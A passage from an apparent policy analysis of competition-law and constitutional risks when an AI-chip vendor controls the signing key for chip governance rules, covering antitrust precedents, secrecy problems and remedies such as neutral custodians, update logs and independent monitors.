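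Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict, and argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The states want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. They say that without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. They are still arguing about what the 2025 order requires.

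Judge Brinkema also declined to break up Google's advertising business, in a ruling made public in September 2026. She chose rules of conduct that limit how far Google can favour its own advertising services, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026), Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute complains that the judges "refused to take away the company's dangerous competitive weapons". The institute had filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. A judge who took the same approach to a chipmaker would leave it with the policy key and tell it to use the key fairly, and someone would then have to check every update.

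### Would a safety check that exempted the vendor's own cloud be legal?

Suppose a vendor that dominates the market for AI chips signs an update that requires a safety check on every large job. The check slows those jobs by 5%. The vendor exempts its own cloud, which has about 5% of the cloud market, because its staff already inspect large jobs there. No government has asked for the check or approved the exemption.

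Under EU law, a rival cloud provider would first cite the Google Shopping case. The vendor lets everyone use its chips but applies a burdensome test only to other companies, much as Google did with its Panda algorithm. The rival would not need to prove the vendor's intent. It also would not need to show that the vendor dominated the cloud market, because EU law covers a company that uses its power in one market to gain an advantage in another.

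It would have to show that the rule could restrict competition. EU law sets no fixed minimum for this, but a 5% slowdown is much less serious than losing 85% of one's visitors. The rival's case would be stronger if clouds competed closely on price, or if customers wanting to train large models had begun moving to the vendor's cloud.

The vendor would then defend the exemption as a security measure. It might well persuade a court that the check itself was useful, but the exemption would be harder to justify because other clouds could also hire staff to inspect large jobs. If the vendor had never offered them the same exemption on the same conditions, it would have trouble showing that the different treatment was necessary. It would probably win if it had made that offer and they had declined to meet the conditions.

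An American court would begin with what the vendor had done to its competitors. The vendor would cite Trinko to argue that it had no duty to give them the same terms as its own cloud. The competitors could answer that the vendor had slowed down chips they already owned, which is not a refusal to deal. Their description seems better, but no court has ruled on it.

Their bigger problem would be the vendor's small share of the cloud market. In Trinko, the Supreme Court also said that a company which uses one monopoly to get ahead in a second market breaks the law only if it is dangerously likely to monopolise the second market too. A cloud business with a 5% share is far too small to meet that test. The rivals would do better to argue, as the government did against Microsoft, that the rule protected the vendor's original monopoly. This might work for Google or Amazon, which design their own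 chips and could threaten the vendor's chip business, but it would not work for a neocloud that only buys chips. The FTC might still help the neocloud, because it can also sue under a broader law, as it did in the Intel case.

If the case reached the security defence, the rivals would have an advantage Epic lacked. Epic had to persuade the judges that a method Apple used on a different product would work on the iPhone. The rivals could point to staff inspections, which the vendor had accepted on the same chips as a substitute for the check.

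## Would a government mandate shield the chipmaker from competition law?

In that example, no government had asked for the safety check. If one had, the vendor could argue that it was only obeying the law. American and European courts accept this defence for decisions the government made itself, but are much more sceptical when a company made the decision in the government's name. No court has yet applied this defence to rules that a chipmaker signs.

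Suppose a check on large training runs slows some customers more than others. The vendor's legal position would depend on who decided the details.

| Situation | What the government decides | What the vendor still decides | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor acts on its own initiative | Nothing | Everything | None |
| The vendor fills in a broad mandate | That chips must have an effective check | The method, size limit, exemptions and timing | Little, unless an agency really reviews those choices |
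| The vendor signs a regulator's exact text | Every line of the rule | When to sign, whom to warn early, which faults to repair first | Strong for the rule itself, little for the rest |

The Chip Security Act would probably create a broad mandate, since it accepts many kinds of mechanism and leaves open who would run them.

If a regulator writes the whole text, the vendor can no longer pick a threshold that spares its own clusters. The regulator could also publish the text's hash, so anyone could check that the vendor had signed it unaltered. But if the law set no deadline for approvals, the two-week delay that cost the invented cloud company $84 million could still happen.

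### When a competitor interprets the safety code

A broad mandate might require chipmakers to follow an industry standard. The U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned a company that used such a standard against a competitor.

The society, a private non-profit body, published a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In early 1971 a small company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a competing device that included a time delay.

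John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code. The chairman then wrote the reply, and a staff member sent it on the society's stationery without checking it. The reply suggested that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. After Hydrolevel complained, the society conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but customers stayed wary. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value.

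The Court held the society liable because its officials had used the authority it appeared to give them, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The judges reasoned that a more lenient rule would encourage such bodies not to find out what their officials were doing. A standards body that let a vendor's engineers interpret the rules for AI chips would run a similar risk of liability.

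### Asking for a rule and making one

US law gives companies wide freedom to ask the government for rules that hurt their competitors. This protection, known as *Noerr* immunity after a 1961 case, covers even selfish and misleading publicity campaigns. The U.S. Supreme Court limited it in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988).

Many state and local governments took their electrical rules from a code written by a private fire-safety association. The code approved steel tubing for electrical wires, and in 1980 a maker of plastic tubing asked the association to approve its product too. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel tubing, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. They paid over $100,000 for the recruits' expenses and directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

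Allied Tube argued that influencing the code was the best way to influence the governments that copied it, so its campaign deserved the same protection as lobbying. The Court disagreed because the association had no official authority, many of its voters had money at stake, and Allied Tube had organised the vote that made the decision rather than merely trying to persuade an independent body.

Allied Tube was held liable even though it had followed the association's rules and, the jury found, acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic tubing was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, because burning plastic might give off toxic fumes. The jury awarded the plastic company $3.8 million, which the law tripled. The award covered only the harm the code did by itself, not the harm done by governments that had adopted it.

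By this reasoning, a vendor that persuaded the Commerce Department to require special approval for clusters above 20,000 chips would probably be protected, even if it had picked the number to catch a competitor. The protection would not cover a vendor that set the same limit itself. Allied Tube's lawyer conceded that it would not apply if steel companies had held a veto over changes to the code, and a vendor with the only policy key would have that kind of veto.

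A regulator's text can still favour the vendor, because a regulator with few chip engineers may copy the vendor's draft, including its numbers. A court would normally treat the resulting text as the government's own decision.

Both of these cases also involved several parties working together, whereas a vendor that writes and signs its own policy updates acts alone. US law treats agreements between companies more strictly than the conduct of a single company. Even without immunity, the vendor could still win, since a rival would have to overcome the Trinko precedent and prove that the update helped create or protect a monopoly.

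### Dentists and teeth whitening

A government can also give competitors official power over a market. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), a U.S. Supreme Court case, practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state board that regulated dentistry. When other businesses began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained, mostly about the low prices, and a board official said the board was "going forth to do battle". The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, many of which warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. Although the law did not mention teeth whitening, the letters drove the competitors out of the market.

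States can restrict competition without breaking federal competition law. The Court held that a board controlled by people who compete in the market shares this immunity only if the state has clearly chosen to restrict competition and actively supervises how the board does it. A supervisor must:

- review the substance of the decision, not just the procedure
- have the power to veto or change it
- actually make a decision, since having the power to do so isn't enough
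- not compete in the market itself.

The Court was concerned that people in the dentists' position may confuse their own interests with the state's without noticing, though it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

An earlier case, *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), shows how strict these requirements can be. Insurers jointly set their fees and filed them with state officials, and the fees took effect unless the officials objected in time. The Court held that the officials' silence did not count as supervision when nobody had really examined the fees. A regulator might likewise fail to supervise a chipmaker if it received a chip update every three months and let each one through unless somebody objected.

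The dental board had also avoided a check by sending letters instead of issuing formal rules, which a commission appointed by the legislature had to approve. A vendor could similarly avoid review by presenting a new restriction as a bug fix, especially if both went through the same process.

The supervision test applies to power granted by a US state. It would apply directly if California, for example, required governed chips and let the vendor set the details. Chip rules are more likely to come from the federal government, and courts apply a different test to federal rules.

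### Federal mandates and implied immunity

Congress can explicitly grant immunity from competition law. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, companies that cooperate in an approved voluntary agreement have a defence against competition claims if the government actively supervises the agreement and they do not use it to break competition law on purpose. When a federal law has no immunity provision, a company has to argue that immunity is implied because the regulation and competition law clearly conflict, an argument courts are reluctant to accept.

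In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court held that securities regulation shielded ten investment banks from a competition lawsuit. Investors had accused the banks of conspiring to overcharge buyers of newly issued shares. The Court threw out the case because the securities regulator had power over this conduct and was using it, and courts applying competition law might impose rules that conflicted with the regulator's. The banks won even though the regulator disapproved of the alleged conduct.

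The Court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973). Otter Tail, an electricity company, refused to sell wholesale power to some towns that wanted to replace the company with their own utilities, or to carry power to them from other suppliers. A federal commission regulated the industry, but the refusals were the company's own business decision, so competition law still applied.

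A vendor that chose the details of a broad mandate itself would look more like Otter Tail. It could have obeyed the law without favouring its own cloud, so there would be no real conflict between the two sets of rules. Its position would improve if the Commerce Department examined every update closely, as the securities regulator did with share sales. If the regulator had dictated the text, the conflict would be obvious, because a competition court could order the vendor to remove something the law required.

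Congress could rule out immunity by stating that competition law still applies, as it did in the telephone law behind Trinko. In that case, the Supreme Court still counted the regulation in Verizon's favour, because regulators were already dealing with the problem. A mandate could therefore weaken a rival's case even if it gave the chipmaker no immunity.

#### Wartime vanadium

The closest precedent on the facts is probably *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide*, from 1962. During the Second World War, the Canadian government made a Union Carbide subsidiary the sole buyer and distributor of vanadium, a metal used to strengthen steel, for Canadian industry. Continental Ore, a small American competitor, had been shipping a vanadium product to a Canadian customer every month. Continental said the subsidiary shut it out and divided its business between Union Carbide and another large producer. When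 Continental complained to the Canadian official in charge, he referred the company back to the Union Carbide group.

The lower courts refused to consider this evidence, reasoning that the Canadian government controlled the trade. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they were wrong, finding nothing to suggest that Canadian law had "in any way compelled discriminatory purchasing" or that any official had approved it. The subsidiary had used its own discretion, so its official role was no defence for Union Carbide.

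Like the subsidiary, a chipmaker with a policy key would have government authority over a strategic product that its competitors need. But the Court only sent the case back for a new trial and did not decide whether Continental Ore's account was true. The case also involved an alleged conspiracy, and power delegated by a foreign government rather than by Congress.

### Can Congress give a company power over its competitors?

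A rival could also challenge the mandate itself. Under the US Constitution's *private nondelegation doctrine*, Congress cannot give government power to private parties without keeping control of how they use it. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* traces the doctrine to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). In that case, Congress had let large coal producers and miners' representatives agree on wages and hours that also bound producers who disagreed. The Supreme Court struck this down, objecting that those given the power had interests that "may be and often are adverse" to those of their competitors.

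Congress then passed a new coal law, under which boards of producers could only propose minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in 1940.

#### Amtrak

The outcome of the dispute over Amtrak, the national passenger railway, also depended on who had the final say. Amtrak runs mostly on tracks owned by freight railways and competes with them for space. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and a federal agency to jointly write punctuality standards that could help Amtrak win damages from freight railways that delayed its trains. If the two could not agree, an arbitrator would decide.

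An appeals court rejected Amtrak's role in setting standards in 2013 as a delegation to a private company. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2015, because the government controlled Amtrak closely enough for Amtrak to count as part of it. The appeals court ruled against the scheme again in 2016 because it was unfair for a self-interested company to regulate its competitors. In 2018 the court struck out the arbitrator, so Amtrak could no longer get a standard adopted without the agency's consent, and let the rest of the scheme stand.

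#### Telephone subsidies and horse racing

The Supreme Court considered private delegation again in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. American telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. The regulator, the FCC, put a private company in charge of running the fund, and the company estimates how much money the fund needs. According to Oyez, a website about the Court, the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and makes the final decisions. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, finding that the FCC relied on the company "only for non-binding advice", in the words of SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*.

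Under FCC rules, the estimates take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The constitutional test may therefore allow more inaction by a regulator than the *Ticor* decision does. An agency that let updates through with little scrutiny might satisfy the Constitution without giving the vendor any immunity from competition law.

Courts still disagree about the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress created in 2020 to regulate thoroughbred racing. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the FTC had too little control over the Authority's rules. Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, add to or change the rules, and the court accepted that this gave the FTC enough control.

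But the Fifth Circuit (2026) again rejected the Authority's power to enforce the rules. The Authority can investigate people, search premises, impose fines and ask courts for injunctions, and the Fifth Circuit thinks the FTC supervises this too loosely. *Three Times and Counting*, an article on the racing news site Past the Wire, reports that the appeals courts for the Sixth and Eighth Circuits have upheld the law. In *Off to the Races* (2026), the law firm FBT Gibbons expected the dispute to reach the Supreme Court again.

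All these courts would probably let a vendor draft chip rules for an agency that could reject or rewrite them. They might disagree about whether the vendor could decide which owners get operating licences, because that is closer to enforcement. A later review would help the owner less than in racing, because the owner's chips would already have stopped.

*Off to the Races* (2024), a 600 Camp blog post about the earlier version of the ruling, reports that the Fifth Circuit also held that the racing law did not violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment. But five of the nine members of the Authority's board must come from outside the racing industry, so a vendor that regulated its own customers would look more like Amtrak in the 2016 ruling.

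A constitutional challenge would be of limited use to a rival. It could remove the vendor's official power, but would not normally bring damages for lost business. It would also fail against a vendor acting on its own initiative, because the doctrine only limits power that comes from the government.

### The European defence

Under EU law, a company's liability depends on how much choice it had. In the *Ladbroke Racing* case (1997), the Court of Justice held that the competition rules cover only what companies do on their own initiative. A company is not liable if national law required its conduct or left no room for competition at all. It remains liable if the law merely encouraged the conduct or made it easier.

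A regulator's approval did not protect the German telephone company Deutsche Telekom from competition law. It owned the lines into people's homes and rented them to competitors, but charged its own customers so little that competitors could not match its prices profitably. Germany's telecoms regulator had approved the rents and capped the retail prices. The European Commission fined Deutsche Telekom €12.6 million in 2003, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2010, because the company could have raised its retail prices without breaching the caps.

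A broad government mandate would give a chipmaker very little protection from competition law in Europe. If the government dictated the text of a rule, the chipmaker would be protected for the rule's contents, but not for the order in which it processed approvals.

Even a national law that forces a company to restrict competition may protect it only for a time in the EU. An Italian law made match manufacturers join a consortium that divided the market between them. In 2003 the Court of Justice held that Italy's competition authority had to disregard the law if it conflicted with EU competition rules. The authority could not fine the companies for what the law had forced them to do, but could penalise them if they carried on after its decision to disregard the law became final.

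These cases concerned the laws of EU countries. If the US government ordered an American chipmaker to apply a rule in European data centres, it is less clear whether a European court would accept the order as a defence.

### Evidence the rival may never see

Some chip rules would need to be secret. If the government published exactly how a chip detects smuggling, smugglers would know what to avoid. US export-control law already keeps licence applications and related information from the public. But if rivals cannot see the government's order, they have no way to tell whether the government required a slowdown or the chipmaker added it.

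The engineers' society investigated the letter about Hydrolevel's device in 1974, but missed James's part in drafting the question and praised him for being forthright. Hydrolevel learned how the letter had come about only in March 1975, nearly four years after it was written, when James testified to a Senate subcommittee. If the matter had been classified, he might never have testified in public.

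The US government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would endanger national security, even in a lawsuit between private parties. The Greek shipowner Victor Restis sued the campaign group United Against Nuclear Iran for defamation after it accused him of doing business with Iran. The government intervened and said the case would expose state secrets, without explaining publicly what they were. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2015. In Europe, a treaty provision lets countries withhold information if they consider that disclosure would harm their essential security interests.

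Secrecy could also hurt the vendor if it needed a classified order to prove its defence, but a stalemate would usually favour the vendor over its rival. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court could not resolve a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft without revealing secrets, so it left both sides where they were when the lawsuit began. The Court limited that ruling to government contracts, but if a court handled a dispute over a policy update the same way, the rival's chips would stay slow.

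## Which arrangements would limit the risk, and what does each cost?

Giving the policy key to someone other than the vendor would by itself limit the risk less than it appears to, because the vendor would still sign the chip's firmware, which determines what a rule does in practice.

Suppose a neutral body signs a rule that stops any training run at 10^26 operations unless the model has passed a safety test. Firmware on each chip counts the operations, and the chipmaker could release a new version that counts the idle parts of a mixture-of-experts model as working. A rival lab that trains such models might then reach the limit after a third of the permitted work. The neutral body's signature would still be valid because the rule's text would not have changed, and the chipmaker could describe the new version as a correction to the counter.

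Firmware also controls much that no ruleset would cover, such as clock speed and access to memory. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, and some of them run a system processor that "has full access to everything in the GPU". A vendor could use that firmware to slow a chip without changing any policy.

Owners can refuse new firmware for now, but they would lose that protection if a governance scheme made the vendor's firmware compulsory. The safest design would therefore probably require owners to install only the rules and the small program that enforces them. But if a flaw in the chip's own firmware lets owners escape the rules, the authority will have to require a new version, which only the vendor can sign. The authority could at least limit its order to a version that repairs a named flaw, and have someone examine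 that version first.

### Open hardware and public records

A separate guarantee processor would remove the enforcement program from the vendor's control. If it sits on the path of data into and out of the AI chip, it can treat the chip as a black box. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could check the chip's work by recomputing a random sample of the results. It would then not need to rely on a count from the vendor's firmware. Petrie and Aarne also list reading the chip's own performance counters as an option, which would be easier but would lose this advantage.

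Two existing open designs offer a starting point. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is a design for a small security chip. Caliptra, whose founders include AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is for a security block inside data centre processors. Both can check firmware signatures and prove a device's identity, but neither can inspect AI workloads. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor to be able to double-check one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which takes about 1/192 of the chip's power, far more than a small security controller has.

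Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne propose comparing the design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. They also consider giving each device three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide, though they warn that extra processors may make sabotage easier.

The software needs a similar check. With a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file, bit for bit. Customers could then confirm that the signed update matches the source code and contains nothing else. But the vendor would have to publish the source, and Nvidia and AMD keep most of their firmware secret.

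A public log of updates would stop the vendor from quietly giving different customers different versions. Anyone could read the log, nobody could alter it without detection, and chips would reject any update that was not on it. Google's Chrome browser has applied this principle to new website certificates since 2018. Attackers can compare a repaired version with the old one to find the flaw, so urgent repairs would need some allowance, such as letting the vendor log the file's hash at once and publish the source code a few weeks later.

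These measures cost less than most of the alternatives, and they would expose secret rules and hidden code. They would not stop a vendor from openly choosing a threshold that suits it, handling its own cloud's requests first or reading customers' data. They also would not address the AI chip's own firmware, which could still slow the chip even if the guarantee processor beside it were trustworthy.

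### Seven arrangements compared

The other arrangements change who approves an update, how the vendor must behave or what it may own.

| Arrangement | What it mainly blocks | Effect on emergency fixes | Who could capture or block it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral custodian holds the policy key | Lists of owners, self-serving thresholds and exemptions | Slower | Its funders, its host government, engineers on loan from the vendor | The internet's root key |
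| Second signature from a regulator or customers | The same | Slower, and a refusal stops the fix | The second signer | Caliptra's firmware signatures |
| Published reasons and equal dates, with the vendor's own cloud bound first | Early notice, slow approvals, some thresholds | Needs an exception for secret flaws | The vendor, by calling too many updates urgent | BT's network division, 2005 |
| Vendor must show a real security benefit | Lists of owners, exemptions and slowdowns with no good reason | None, if the proof can come later | Whoever judges the proof | The FTC's order on Intel's chips |
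| Barrier between usage data and commercial staff | Misuse of data | None | The vendor's senior managers | Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, 2020 |
| Outside monitor | Slowdowns based on ownership, slow approvals, neglected faults | None | The vendor, if it picks and pays the monitor | The FTC's technical consultants for Intel |
| Separation of chips from clouds and labs | Most of the motive for all seven kinds of favouritism | None | The vendor and its shareholders, through years of litigation | The break-up of AT&T, 1984 |

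### Moving or sharing the key

A custodian would help most if it wrote the rules, or at least understood them well enough to reject a bad one. If it signed whatever the vendor sent, it would do little more than store the keys securely. To write or judge rules, it would need its own chip engineers, and most people with the right experience work for chipmakers. Even a neutral body can end up lending its authority to one company's employee, as the engineers' society did in the Hydrolevel case.

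ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, has held the master key for the domain name system since 2010. It uses the key about four times a year at ceremonies that anyone can watch online, and volunteers from several countries must be present to unlock the equipment. In February 2020 ICANN postponed a ceremony for several days because a safe would not open. The delay did no harm because ICANN prepares its signatures well in advance. A custodian of the policy keys to AI chips could handle routine renewals this way but would need a much faster procedure for emergencies.

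The vendor might be glad to give up the key. Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that mandatory tracking and throttling mechanisms could expose it to "significant risk and potential liability". A custodian would take on part of that burden.

If every rule change needed a second signature, the vendor would keep its key but couldn't change a rule alone. The flexHEG reports propose similar quorums for states. Caliptra's firmware format already has room for signatures from both the chip's vendor and its owner. For a compulsory rule, a regulator would suit the role of second signer better, because an owner could refuse to sign any rule that restricted it.

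A panel of customers might do better. Rival clouds have the skill to spot a bad threshold and a strong reason to look for one, but they also have reasons to block a good safety rule that costs them money, or to approve one that hurts only customers who aren't on the panel. A fair panel would need to include neoclouds and AI labs, and no single member should have a veto. A regulator has fewer conflicts of that kind, but it may be slow, and foreign customers may not trust it. It may also sign everything it receives, as state officials in the Ticor case let insurers' fees through unexamined.

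The main drawback of both arrangements is that they can delay emergency fixes. The simplest exception would let the vendor sign repairs alone, but the vendor could then avoid review by calling a new restriction a repair. A better version would let the vendor issue an urgent repair at once and require the second signer to examine it within, say, 14 days. The second signer should be able to order a corrected version but not cancel the repair, because cancelling it would bring back the flaw.

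The second signature should cover the guarantee processor's firmware as well as the ruleset, as in the flexHEG design.

### Rules about how the vendor behaves

A vendor could also keep full control of the key but accept limits on how it uses it. One rule could require it to publish its reasons, so that it committed to an explanation before anyone complained. Another could bar it from giving its own cloud business drafts or approvals before anyone else. The Federal Trade Commission imposed a limited requirement of this kind on Intel, which had to tell Nvidia every year until 2015 which connections its future platforms would use.

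Applying each new rule to the vendor's own cloud first would give the vendor a reason to avoid needless burdens. This would work well for a slow check that affects every cloud, but not for a size limit set just above the vendor's own largest cluster, which wouldn't affect the vendor. Updates that loosen a rule should reach the vendor's cloud last, so that it doesn't benefit before its rivals do.

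The vendor could also be required to prove that each update brings a real security benefit, much as the FTC made Intel justify changes to its chips. Nearly every check on an AI chip has some security benefit, so the vendor should also have to show that no equally effective check would burden its rivals less. For ordinary updates, the proof should come first, but urgent ones should take effect immediately, with the proof due within a fixed time. Whoever judges the proof would need engineers too, or they would have to take the vendor's word.

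A data barrier is a narrower and cheaper arrangement. The vendor would store customers' attestations separately, keep its sales and investment teams from seeing them, and record who opened them. It would lose some commercial insight but could still use the data for repairs. The barrier is weakest at senior management, because the same executives usually oversee both the teams with access and the sales and investment teams. An outside auditor could read the access records but could not find out what managers told each other in conversation.

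### What a monitor could measure

A monitor would check whether the vendor kept these promises. Intel had to submit annual reports for six years and pass on any customer complaints about its compliance. The FTC could also appoint technical consultants to check on Intel, at Intel's expense, up to $2 million over ten years. That averages $200,000 a year, enough for roughly one specialist, which seems very little for checking policy updates that arrive every three months.

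The monitor's best tool against a hidden slowdown is a paired test like those Fog ran on VIA's processor. Run times vary a little for innocent reasons, so one pair of runs proves nothing. The standard formula for the number needed is:

**runs per side = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variation ÷ slowdown)²**

The variation is the standard deviation of the run times. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown of the chosen size. If the variation is 2%, a test for a 3% slowdown needs:

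2 × 7.84 × (2 ÷ 3)² = 6.97, or about **7 runs per side**

For a 1% slowdown, the same formula gives 62.7, or about **63 runs per side**. A slowdown one-third as large takes nine times as many runs because the formula squares the ratio. The costs below assume each run uses 1,000 chips for an hour at $2.50 per chip.

| Slowdown to detect | Runs per side | Cost of both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | $15,000 |
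| 3% | 7 | $35,000 |
| 2% | 16 | $80,000 |
| 1% | 63 | $315,000 |

With so few runs, the formula gives slightly too low a number, so a careful monitor would add one or two runs to each side in the top rows. Even the most expensive test costs little compared with the harm. A 1% slowdown would cost the invented cloud company with 100,000 chips about $21.9 million a year.

A monitor that tested 20 kinds of work at the 5% level would raise one false alarm on average, even if the vendor was honest. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%, it would need about 14 runs per side, instead of 7, to detect a 3% slowdown. With an 80% chance of detection, a single test would miss one real slowdown in five, while two independent tests would both miss only one in 25.

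Making a chip appear to have a different owner is harder. The vendor could give the monitor special chips that can report either identity, but an update might recognise those chips and treat them well. It emerged in 2015 that Volkswagen's diesel cars had similar software, which detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

Renting ordinary chips anonymously from the vendor's cloud and from a rival's would avoid this. The two clouds may differ in cooling or networking, so the monitor should measure both clouds before and after an update and check whether the gap between them changes. This comparison needs four groups of runs and twice as many runs in each, or about 14 per group to detect a 3% slowdown and 126 to detect a 1% slowdown.

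Besides checks that slow one type of model whoever runs it, a paired test would miss:

- a size limit that happens to catch only a rival's clusters
- an exemption for hardware that only the vendor's cloud uses
- earlier notice of a new rule
- commercial use of customers' data
- a fault in equipment that the monitor did not test.

The monitor could similarly test for slow approvals by submitting matching applications under different names. For most other checks, it would need access to the vendor's records and staff. The FTC's order against Intel also provided such access, for five years.

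### Nvidia's promises to China

Nvidia has already promised a government that it would treat customers fairly. In 2019 it agreed to buy Mellanox, an Israeli-American maker of networking equipment, for $6.9 billion. Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020) reports that China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), put Nvidia's share of the world market for GPU accelerators at 90–95%. SAMR feared that Nvidia would use its strength in one product to force customers to buy the other, or make its chips work badly with competitors' network equipment. It approved the deal in April 2020 on seven conditions. It kept two of them secret, and Conventus Law (2020) lists the other five:

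- Nvidia must not tie sales of the two products together in China, or give customers who buy them separately worse service, prices or software functions.
- It must supply both products to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- Each product must keep working with other companies' equipment.
- Mellanox's communication software must stay open source.
- Nvidia must protect confidential information that it receives from competing manufacturers.

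The last condition is a precedent for a data barrier. According to Akin Gump, Nvidia had to store the information separately, train its staff in confidentiality and keep its GPU and networking teams apart. It also had to let customers stockpile up to a year's supply, which the law firm thought was partly a precaution against tighter American export rules. A stockpile would be much less useful against a policy key, because the stored chips would still need the next update before they could work. The conditions were to last at least six years, after which Nvidia could ask SAMR to remove them.

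SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding on 15 September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the law. CTech's *China rules Nvidia violated antitrust law in Mellanox case* noted that the brief announcement didn't explain what Nvidia had done wrong. Nvidia replied that it complied with the law in all respects. US export controls had required Nvidia to sell weaker chips in China, and Nvidia later wrote in the August 2026 filing that SAMR considered this unfair discrimination against Chinese customers.

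The timing suggests that politics played a part. American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). That weekend China had begun an anti-dumping investigation into some American chips, PBS reported. In the same week, PYMNTS relayed a Financial Times report that China had dropped its case against Google and was turning to Nvidia.

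The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (November 2025) that China would end its competition investigations of American chip companies. Nine months later, Nvidia still warned investors in a filing that SAMR, China's competition regulator, might reach a final conclusion and impose penalties. No final decision is publicly known.

The case provides little evidence about whether promises stop favouritism, because nobody has publicly shown that Nvidia favoured its own business. But it shows that a promise of equal treatment can conflict with another country's law. A chipmaker that used a policy key to enforce American export rules might face the same accusation in China with every update.

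A vendor's promise not to discriminate between customers has to name its own cloud as the benchmark. Otherwise the vendor could treat every outside customer equally and still treat them all worse than its own cloud. *An Overview of Recent FRAND Remedies in China* (2022), by Bai, Man and Yan, lawyers at Clifford Chance, describes several European cases in which the merged company had to give outsiders terms no worse than its own business received. The Chinese conditions they studied did not expressly make that comparison.

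Bai and colleagues also doubt that China's usual monitors can do the job. Most are law and accounting firms, which know little about whether two offers of a technical product are equivalent, and SAMR lacks the expertise and staff to check for itself. Europe has tried other methods. When two Italian mobile-mast businesses merged, the European Commission arranged for network experts to settle disputes over terms. In a Nordic television merger, customers could go to arbitration, and the company had to honour their existing agreements until the arbitrators decided.

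A similar rule for AI chips would let an owner keep running them under the old ruleset during a dispute, so that the vendor couldn't win by waiting. This would suit disputes over an exemption or a slow check, but it would be too dangerous if the new rule was meant to stop an immediate threat.

### Separating chips from clouds and labs

Separation would reduce a chipmaker's motive to favour its own businesses, rather than block each way of doing so. A chipmaker with no cloud business, no AI lab and no financial interest in either would gain little by slowing a customer's chips. It could still want to weaken customers that design their own chips, and a government could still misuse the key, so a second signature would still be needed.

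The United States used this remedy on AT&T, which had controlled both long-distance calls and most local telephone networks. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its local companies in 1984. The settlement barred the new local companies from selling most long-distance service, so they had no long-distance business to favour until Congress began to lift the ban in 1996.

Britain tried a milder version. In 2005 BT, the former state telephone monopoly, put its local network into a division called Openreach. BT promised to supply competitors with the same products as its own retail business, at the same prices and on the same dates. Competitors kept complaining, and in 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company, though BT would still own it. That year the regulator fined BT £42 million because Openreach had wrongly reduced its compensation to other telecoms companies for late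 installations. So even a division with its own staff and a duty of equal treatment may need close supervision.

The cost of separation depends on what the chipmaker owns. Nvidia could sell its shares in other companies, worth about $94 billion in July 2026, and keep the business that earns most of its money. It would also have to end its revenue-sharing deals and guarantees, or much of the motive for favouritism would remain. Some neoclouds might then struggle to borrow, which would leave customers with fewer alternatives to the biggest clouds.

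Separation would require Google to split its TPU business from Google Cloud and Gemini. The company designs these products together, and customers benefit when engineers can adapt a chip to the models that will run on it. American judges have refused to make Google sell even its browser or part of its advertising business. If Google began to control TPUs in other companies' data centres through policy updates, requiring an outside signature on those updates would be much easier than breaking up the company.
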